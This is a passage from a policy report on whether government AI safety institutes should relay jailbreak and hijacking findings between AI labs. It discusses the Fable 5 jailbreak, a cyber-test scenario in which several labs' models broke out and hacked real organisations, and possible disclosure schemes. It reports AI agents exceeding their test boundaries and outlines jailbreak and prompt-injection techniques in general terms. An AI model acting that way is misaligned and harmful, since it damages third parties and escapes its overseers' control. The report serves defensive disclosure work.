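A rival lab could learn from this that a well-known jailbreak still worked on a major competitor's model, and could check its own models for the same weakness. But the announcement was aimed more at people choosing which model to use. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

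DeepSeek may have gained the most technical information. It could read about its models' weaknesses without an agreement with CAISI and use the results to improve its next model. The announcement does not mention any private notice to the company.

The second report, on 1 May 2026, was less useful to developers working on safeguards because CAISI published no results on jailbreaks or hijacking this time. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine capability benchmarks and found that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, it solved an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

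To estimate the gap, CAISI gave each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task was σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then chose the scores that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, so it had data on many more models than the four whose results it listed benchmark by benchmark.

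American developers could use these figures to compare their models with each other's as well as with DeepSeek's. Some of the figures came from tests the developers could not run themselves, including a programming test that CAISI built and kept private so that developers could not train their models on it. OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from their scores how their released models compared on that test, but not what to fix.

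### Confidentiality or national security?

Confidentiality explains some of the difference in how CAISI treats Chinese and American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so CAISI did not owe DeepSeek confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic could also stop giving CAISI access to their unreleased models if it embarrassed them, but DeepSeek had given no early access that it could withdraw.

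But confidentiality can't fully explain this, because CAISI can also test American models after their release. In a 2025 study, it reported a serious weakness in a partner's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In late 2024, it and AISI had reported that they could usually get around the same model's safeguards.

The government's priorities had changed by the time CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models. According to NIST, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's summary also lists assessing the capabilities of American systems among CAISI's tasks, but it does not mention publishing those assessments. The assessments found from after July 2025 are of Chinese models, first DeepSeek's and later Kimi K3, with American models included for comparison.

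So CAISI had been told to publish on Chinese models and had few legal reasons not to. It had no such instruction for American models, and its partners' confidentiality gave it a reason to be careful. It is hard to say whether the instruction or confidentiality mattered more without seeing the agreements, which might allow CAISI to publish far more than it has.

Events in June 2026 are more informative. Press accounts of the officials' instruction do not mention an exception that would let CAISI continue to publish on DeepSeek. If officials had only wanted to protect companies' secrets, they could have stopped reports on American partners alone.

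### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal was the first to report, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies put President Trump's executive order on testing advanced models into effect. Trump had signed the order a week earlier. The sources said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. None of the accounts found for this report quotes a written instruction.

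In its reply, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the halt. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work, according to the Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as a pause and reported that neither the White House nor CAISI had immediately responded to the publication.

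The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. If the halt was meant as a pause, it has outlasted the reason given for it, because the order gave agencies 60 days to set up the new tests and an official said on 3 August that the tests were final. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Rivalry within the government may have played a part. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. According to CNA, a senior Commerce Department official later said that around April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI. If so, one of the people who silenced CAISI may already have been helping to run it.

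There is little sign that the tested companies asked for the halt. According to the Journal, OpenAI had been telling officials that CAISI was important and should keep its powers. OpenAI had also publicly called for CAISI to have more resources. It may still not have wanted CAISI to publish flaws in OpenAI's models, but its support makes a complaint about confidentiality a less likely cause of the halt.

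Some members of Congress objected. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a letter dated 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. In August, five Democratic senators raised a related issue, asking for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to restrict access to advanced models (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

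Some work involving CAISI has still become public since the halt. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI seems to have appeared afterwards, and in October it helped publish the voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that on 28 October the company Scale AI, an outside partner, released DualChem, which CAISI helped with. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful ends.

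Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best were right about 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often after rating the risk high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Other developers could check whether their own models make the same mistake, but they may not be able to use DualChem to do it. A Scale executive said the company was keeping the data private so that models could not learn the answers. Scale had a formal research agreement with CAISI and was publishing a test it had helped build, so this case doesn't show that CAISI could publish the results of a confidential test of a partner's model.

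### What other developers lose

The halt probably hurt other developers more through lost general research than through lost warnings about specific flaws. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only a handful of public reports have turned up, so competitors already had no access to most of what it learned about American models. But if the halt covers research like the hijacking study, as the Associated Press report suggests, developers have lost a source of free tests and advice.

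Suppose CAISI now discovers that an attacker can take over OpenAI's next agent by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. CAISI can still tell OpenAI, since two sources told Transformer in July that the centre's testing and research were continuing. In 2025 it might also have published a study after OpenAI had fixed the problem. Without that study or a private warning, Google would have to wait until OpenAI published the flaw, AISI or another researcher found it, or an attacker used it.

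CAISI could also try the attack on Google's agent during its next test, but such retesting would help only the five developers known to have agreements with the centre. A start-up without an agreement could previously download the centre's hijacking test and read its advice, but CAISI would not test its agent, so the start-up would not learn about a new attack that way.

The June order's instruction to share cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate" could be another way for findings to reach other labs, but it is unclear who would decide what is appropriate. Budd wrote that the NSA director decides. The text published by the White House does mention sharing before it says that the NSA director makes "such a determination", but that phrase more naturally refers to deciding whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

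On either reading, CAISI does not make the decision. The order also would not clearly let agencies warn Google about the calendar attack, which exposes a weakness in an agent's defences rather than a hacking ability.

CAISI's leaders have had little time to set up a private route. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, Fall said they would help CAISI expand its work "in the public interest". He did not say whether that included telling one company about a flaw in another's model.

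## Did warnings travel between labs in the incidents of 2026?

The institutes had chances to pass warnings between labs in the summer of 2026, after a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and after a series of cyber tests in which models from four companies broke into the systems of real organisations. Warnings spread mostly because companies published what had happened or a shared contractor told its customers. The accounts cited below, which run to September 2026, include no case of CAISI relaying a finding to another developer, and only one small case that might count as AISI doing so.

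Most of these findings came from tests run by developers or contractors, so the incidents can show whether the institutes relay warnings at all, but little about how they handle the results of their own tests.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Washington Examiner's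 *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also competes with it by building AI models. Amazon's finding went to the White House, and it is unclear whether the company had told Anthropic first.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat. A letter followed at about 5:20 p.m., barring all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone's access that night.

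Anthropic complained in a public statement that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*). But it also wrote that it had reviewed the report, so it knew what the researchers had done by the time it responded.

Anthropic argued that the method gave an attacker almost nothing, though it did not deny that the method worked. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it believed the jailbreak had only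 got requests of this kind past the filters.

Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, when it badly needed the order lifted. It also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who said she was not being paid. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending computer systems need every day. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and either fixing it or pausing access.

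Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". By then, CAISI was under orders not to publish its assessments, so this account of its view comes from the company it tested.

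### Who else learned how the jailbreak worked?

CAISI presumably knew the method, since it tested the filter Anthropic had built to block it. CAISI could have tried the method on models from the four other developers it had agreements with, or told those developers about it. Neither step appears in the published accounts of the episode.

There may have been little to pass on. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. If so, rival models were too weak for the flaw to matter. Anthropic thought other models could do the same work without any jailbreak, which would mean the flaw was not serious. Warning other labs was not urgent on either view, though a company about to release a model as capable as Mythos would still have wanted to know what had alarmed the White House.

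Other developers could also learn the outline of the method from public sources. Anthropic summarised it in its statement on 12 June, within hours of receiving the letter, and Moussouris had published a fuller account by 16 June. A private warning from CAISI could have added the exact prompts from Amazon's report, but the general approach was probably no longer secret after 12 June.

According to Moussouris's account, which Willison quoted, Amazon's researchers had tried their requests on Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, which are all Anthropic models. Their report therefore could not have shown whether OpenAI's or Google's models had the same weakness. Anthropic did the comparison itself, and OpenAI could read about GPT-5.5's abilities in Anthropic's press statement. CAISI would have been a more neutral choice to make the comparison.

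Some developers may have known about the jailbreak before Anthropic did. Axios did not name the other companies that called the government or say what they knew. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had broken the safeguards. If any of those companies build competing models, they probably learned of the weakness from Amazon or from their own tests.

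AISI had separately found a jailbreak. CNAS, citing the safety document Anthropic issued with Fable 5, reports that AISI's testers got past the safeguards in a single exchange within hours and extended the attack to longer tasks within days. Anthropic chose to publish this, so competitors could learn that AISI had succeeded. The public record doesn't show whether AISI told any of them how it did so.

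After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Drafting it without discussing the case that prompted it would have been hard, so these companies may have learned more about the case than the public did. Anthropic also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identified significant jailbreaks, but it did not promise to notify other developers.

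A new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets outside researchers tell any other company whose models are affected, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. This is unusual. Researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks sign confidentiality agreements that do not clearly let them warn a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs could therefore have warned each other about Fable 5 without either institute, but how much they use this channel is not public.

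### The models that reached real organisations

The second set of events was more serious for other developers because the same mistake affected several of them. In each case, a company or its contractor was testing a model's hacking ability with some safeguards off, and the model attacked real systems outside the test.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who made it public |
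|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google | May | Not known; the contractor says it told all affected labs in late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | Suspicious activity on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
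| OpenAI (contractor's test) | Not given | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta | Not given | When the contractor notified it; date not given | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |

The contractor was Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that builds simulated networks for testing AI models. It was involved in every case in the table except the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That breach happened during an internal OpenAI test.

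Irregular had left an internet connection open in a test that was supposed to be sealed, and had invented a target company whose name turned out to match a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures about its tests to one underlying problem in a single scenario. A spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Griffin and Metz identified Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1 in Bloomberg's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

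A lab was unlikely to notice the problem by chance. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had attacked real organisations in six of them. Irregular said such cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a lab that read 1,000 random runs would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing a case. Even an incomplete warning would have helped by giving a lab a reason to search all its records.

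### How the news spread

The first useful warning was a public announcement by Hugging Face on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day. OpenAI (2026) published a preliminary account on 21 July.

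OpenAI also told the maker of the affected program about a previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited. The maker could then send a fix to every lab that uses the program, without an institute having to warn them.

Anthropic read OpenAI's announcement and began searching its own records on 23 July. It halted all its cyber tests that day, had found its three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular on 27 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). When it published its account on 30 July, it encouraged other labs to do similar reviews.

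Irregular reviewed its logs after working on the problem with a customer, evidently Anthropic. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's case. OpenAI (2026) added that Irregular "has also communicated about related incidents involving other labs", which could mean either that Irregular told OpenAI about those incidents or that it told each lab about its own. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

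This resembles how a government institute could pass warnings between labs. A discovery about Anthropic's models led Irregular, a tester the labs shared, to look for the same problem elsewhere, and within days it was alerting Anthropic's competitors. Irregular could do this without revealing anything secret about Claude, because the fault lay in its own test and each customer needed to hear only about its own model. It could also protect every customer at once by fixing the test. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

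Irregular had stronger reasons to act than AISI or CAISI usually would. Its mistake had contributed to the break-ins, and its customers would have been angry if they later learned it had kept quiet. An institute doesn't cause the flaws it finds in a company's model, and it may annoy that company by telling others about them.

AISI appears once in this chain, after its own cyber tests went wrong in late July. According to OpenAI, AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI "and another lab" had acted outside the test. AISI published its account on 4 August, so OpenAI apparently heard about a competitor's model one day before the public did.

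This message barely counts as a private warning. A day's notice before publication gave OpenAI little advantage, and the message was mainly about OpenAI's own model. AISI could hardly have explained one of that model's actions without mentioning the other lab, because the action had relied on something the other lab's agent had left online. Still, the message suggests that AISI is sometimes willing to tell one company about the behaviour of another company's model.

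It is also unclear whether labs warn the institutes. AISI began those tests on 25 July, two days after Anthropic had halted its own, and one of the models it tested was Mythos 5, which had been involved in one of Anthropic's three incidents. Anthropic said it notified Irregular that week, along with the organisations its models had broken into. If it didn't also tell AISI, AISI started a risky test without knowing what Anthropic had just learned about the same model. A warning might not have changed the outcome, because AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, whereas the access in Anthropic's tests was a mistake.

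### No warning, or a confidential one?

The simplest explanation for the lack of any record is that the institutes did not relay these findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each explained how they had learned of the problem, and between them they credited Irregular, AISI's report on its own tests, and OpenAI's public announcement. They would have had little reason to leave out a helpful tip from CAISI. OpenAI thanked AISI by name for investigating what went wrong in AISI's own July tests and sharing its findings.

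CAISI would also have had little time to give other labs a useful private warning. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after working it out, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents six days after finding them. CAISI would have had to learn of the problem, decide whom to tell and get any necessary permission before those disclosures.

CAISI may not have learned of the incident in time to warn other labs. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the policy research group IAPS, points out that what policymakers know about such an incident depends on what companies choose to disclose. CAISI did not advise developers to report these incidents to it until October. According to CNAS, the government had no established process in June for receiving a jailbreak and testing it on other companies' models.

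The Google case shows how well a private warning can stay hidden. Irregular said it had notified "all relevant labs" in late July, according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. It declined to answer when reporters asked whether any labs besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were affected, according to The Record. Irregular published its findings in mid-August, in a post covered by Johnson (2026) in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google had not publicly discussed its own case.

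Google confirmed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular says it sent its notices. Google said it saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped itself each time (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests (Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). A spokesperson said the company had also notified authorities (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*), but the report does not name the authorities or give a date.

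If a contractor and one of the world's largest companies could keep such a notice quiet for seven weeks, a government institute could probably do the same. Officials also had chances to speak to the labs privately. In early August the White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to discuss its new voluntary cyber tests. Rozen reported the plan days after Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures, so the incidents could easily have come up. Nothing published about the meeting shows that CAISI used it to pass on a finding.

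More likely than not, neither institute told OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta about the Irregular problem before those companies learned of it another way. The case that the institutes gave no warning is weaker for developers that have published no account of their own, such as xAI, because an institute could have warned them without any public record of it.

An early private warning could have made the most difference in Google's case. If Google knew in May that its model had reached real companies, a message to Irregular or CAISI could have led to a repair two months sooner and perhaps prevented some of the later break-ins. If Google first heard in late July, its silence did other labs much less harm, because Irregular was already telling the affected ones. Google has not said publicly when it found out.

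## Should the institutes tell other labs more, and how could they do it?

In July 2026 a contractor, Irregular, heard about a fault from one lab and warned competing labs about the same fault within days. AISI and CAISI could do something similar, since each tests several companies' models and can notice when a weakness in one is likely to affect another. They have good reason to warn other developers about serious jailbreaks if they leave out whose model they tested. They have less reason to share findings that a competitor can't act on, such as test scores.

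### Why an institute should warn other labs

A company rarely sees a competitor's unreleased model or the design of its safeguards. The institutes see both, and they don't sell models, so they gain nothing by withholding findings from other labs.

Fixing a flaw in one company's model also does limited good if another company's model still has it, because attackers can switch models. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran each one against four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5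 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

These results also show that warnings have limits, since the techniques were already public and Google and xAI could have learned about them without a government's help. Companies sometimes ignore warnings too. In October 2025, safety researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

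A message from a government institute would be harder to ignore, but some companies may not want one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who think developers avoid documenting their models' risks because the documents could help someone sue them for negligence. A private warning would therefore help most when the attack is new and the recipient has the staff and the will to fix the weakness it exploits.

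### Objections and replies

A developer could respond to a warning about its model by no longer sharing models with the institute. The institutes can't compel access, so this is a serious risk. But OpenAI credits the two institutes with real security improvements in its products, and a developer that left would lose that help, along with any warnings about flaws found elsewhere.

Governments could also make leaving more expensive. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring large developers to pass a security review to qualify for US government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Tom's Hardware reported that month that the administration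 was already planning to phase out government use of Anthropic's tools, so the rule might not have worked on that company.

Another worry is that competitors would gain commercially. An institute can leave out release dates and safeguard designs, but it can't always separate safety from commercial value. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that research to make AI systems safer also makes them more reliable. If CAISI told Google how to stop attackers hijacking its agents, Google would have a better product to sell against OpenAI's.

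A warning could also leak to attackers, and the risk grows with each recipient. But staying silent doesn't remove the flaw, and attackers may find it themselves. An institute could reduce the risk by waiting until the tested developer has fixed the flaw, then telling only the security teams at a few companies. Open-weight developers are a harder case because they can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A warning could help them improve their next model, but if it leaked, everyone still using the current one would be in danger.

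The government may also want to keep a flaw for its own use, such as against a foreign system. In May 2026, 35 members of the US House of Representatives asked the National Cyber Director for rules on when officials could publish sensitive findings by AI systems, when they should share them only with trusted defenders and when they should keep them inside government, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. The members were mainly concerned about software flaws, but the same choice arises with jailbreaks. An agency that keeps a jailbreak secret leaves American companies' public models vulnerable to anyone else who discovers it.

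The flaw may also not exist in other models. FAR.AI's attacks failed completely on two of the four models it tested, and testers tailored some of their 2025 attacks to Anthropic's defences. One false alarm would take a competitor's engineer a few hours to investigate, but a company that received many would start to ignore them. The institute could avoid most false alarms by first trying the attack on the other companies' models.

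### Thurnherr's framework for sharing between governments

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, has worked out the most detailed rules for what the institutes should share. Her rules cover what AISI and its American counterpart should tell the International Network of AISIs, a group of similar government institutes in other countries, rather than labs.

She proposes checking first whether sharing would build trust, expertise or agreement within the network. If it would, the institute should ask whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help others build more capable AI or threaten national security. The answers sort information into three classes:

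| Class | What the institute should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share by default | Testing standards, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Results of pre-deployment tests, shared after release; detailed testing methods |
| "High Trust" | Withhold from the network by default, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Results of pre-deployment tests, shared before release; proprietary details of a model |

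AISI's transfer of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results to the US institute in 2024 would fit the exception for trusted allies.

Thurnherr's distinction between sharing before and after release is also useful for warnings to companies. Before release, a test result can reveal what a competitor is about to launch. After release, outsiders can attack the model themselves, so the institute gives away less by describing a weakness. Thurnherr adds that the amount of detail matters even after release. This also applies to companies, since a lab can test its model against a general technique without seeing a competitor's scores.

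But Thurnherr worried that results shared with foreign institutes might leak to a developer's competitors, whereas a private warning gives a competitor information deliberately. The competitor can then fix a product that millions of people use, while a foreign institute can use a finding to improve its own tests.

Waiting for the tested model's release could therefore be a mistake. Suppose AISI finds a jailbreak in an unreleased OpenAI model in March and has good reason to think it also works on a Google model already in public use. If OpenAI launches its model in May, Google's users could be exposed for two months while AISI waits. The timing of a warning to a company should depend more on whether that company's model is public than on whether the tested model is.

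### When would a warning be worth the risk?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the way an institute sends a warning. The numbers are illustrative, and harm and benefit are in the same arbitrary units.

Let H be the harm the institute expects to prevent at other developers. Let q be the added chance that the tested developer withdraws access because of the warning, and V the value of the findings the institute would otherwise make with that developer in future. The warning is worthwhile if:

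H > q × V

Suppose CAISI finds a jailbreak in Lab A's model and is considering warning the other four developers it has agreements with. Each has a 50% chance of having the same flaw. If a developer has it, an attacker has a 20% chance of exploiting it before the developer discovers it, which would cause 20 units of harm. A detailed warning has a 50% chance of preventing that harm. The expected harm prevented, H, is therefore 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 × 0.5, or 4 units. If V, the value of Lab A's continued cooperation, is 100 units, CAISI should send the warning only if it raises the chance of losing that cooperation by less than 4 percentage points.

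| How CAISI sends the warning | Harm prevented (H) | Added chance of losing access (q) | Expected loss (q × V) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Lab A, without its consent | 4 | 10% | 10 | −6 |
| Leaves out Lab A's name and identifying details | 3.2 | 2% | 2 | +1.2 |
| Has Lab A's consent in advance | 4 | 0.5% | 0.5 | +3.5 |

Leaving out identifying details makes the warning a little less useful, because recipients know less about how the attack worked. In the table, the chance of preventing harm falls from 50% to 40%. But the risk of losing Lab A falls much more, so the warning becomes worthwhile.

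Getting consent in advance does even better, but Lab A might refuse to sign an agreement that includes a consent clause. If the chance of refusal is 5%, the expected loss is 5 units, which is more than CAISI would gain from one warning but less than it would gain from two. The clause is therefore a better idea if CAISI expects to find shared flaws regularly.

The answer can change with the severity of the flaw. If an attack would cause 200 units of harm instead of 20, H rises to 40, and CAISI should warn the other labs even if it has to name Lab A without consent. If the attack would cause only 1 unit, even the anonymous warning isn't worth the risk.

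The calculation leaves out leaks and how other companies would react. If all five developers became 10% more likely to leave because they no longer trusted CAISI with their secrets, the expected loss would be 50 units. Nobody outside the institutes can estimate these risks well. No developer is known to have withdrawn because an institute shared a finding with a competitor, but there is also no clear record of an institute sharing one.

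### Five ways to share findings

When signing or renewing a testing agreement, an institute could ask the developer for consent to send other companies the technique behind any serious jailbreak, along with general advice, but not the developer's name or safeguard design. METR, the independent testing organisation, has an arrangement that could serve as a template. Its president, Chris Painter, told Congress in September 2026 about its investigation of the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI. Testers may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restrict what they can say about the rest (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

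A consent clause could fail if the two sides disagree about what counts as serious, as Anthropic and the White House did over Fable 5. A common scale would help, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted one for cyber jailbreaks. It gives scores from zero to three for how much an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, and how easy it is to use and to discover. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

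If a developer won't agree to a clause, the institute could send anonymous notices to every lab at once. A notice might describe a general technique, such as spreading a harmful request over several messages, and tell developers how to test for it. Recipients might still guess the source, especially if the notice arrived soon after a test the press had reported. The institute could make guessing harder by combining several findings in a quarterly notice, but then a lab might wait three months to hear about an urgent flaw. Leaving out details could also help hide the source, but the notice may then be too vague to act on.

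When an attack works on one lab's model, an institute could try it on every other partner's model and report to each company only on its own. This would show which companies had the flaw, so the others wouldn't receive false alarms. But retesting takes staff and computing power, which CAISI's small budget may not cover, and it leaves out companies without an agreement with the institute. The first lab might also object if the attack depended on confidential details of its safeguards.

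The institute could also use coordinated disclosure with a deadline, extending what AISI did in February 2026 when it told Anthropic and OpenAI about an attack before publishing it. The institute would tell all affected developers on the same day and give them perhaps 90 days to respond before publishing a general account. The deadline would give slow companies a reason to act.

Deadlines work less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, which a company can often fix completely with a patch. CNAS notes that no model's safeguards can be perfect, because a model learns from examples when to refuse and will misjudge some new cases. A company might block the original prompts within 90 days and still be vulnerable to a variant, and publication could then help attackers. A deadline would also have little force in America while CAISI publishes nothing.

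Congress or Parliament could go furthest by requiring an institute to warn other developers about dangers above a certain severity. The law could protect the tested developer by keeping its name secret, barring recipients from using the warning commercially and barring its use as evidence in lawsuits. In the US, a statute would also settle whether officials may disclose information covered by the Trade Secrets Act.

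But a duty to warn could drive companies away from testing if access remained voluntary. It would probably have to come with mandatory testing, which the administration has so far avoided. Austin and Barsky, in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, note that the June 2026 order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance, though they think it could become the basis for broader regulation. According to MeriTalk, the Democratic senators who questioned the administration's restrictions on models in August also called for a law on evaluating models, but a duty to warn would not address their concern.

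Retesting is the easiest of these to start with, at least where the institute's own staff devised the attack, because it needs no new law and doesn't require telling any company about a competitor. Anonymous notices could come next, and could reach developers that have no agreement with the institute. Consent clauses would have to wait for the next round of negotiations.

### The exchange between companies

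The main existing alternative is for labs to share information directly with each other, without the institutes. In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to them and their dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had already tried this less formally. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

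The agreement addresses some of the worries that make private warnings difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety and security. For instance, a member can use a jailbreak shared by a competitor to strengthen its own safeguards, but not to improve its model for other purposes. The Forum also set up legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

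In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had used the exchange to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). It gave no figures and named no flaw that a member had fixed as a result, so outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works.

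Companies may share most readily when they face a common commercial threat. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by training new ones on the models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. A company has much less reason to tell the others about a jailbreak that embarrasses only itself.

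The exchange also leaves out some labs. In May 2026 its six participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not among them, though its Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments.

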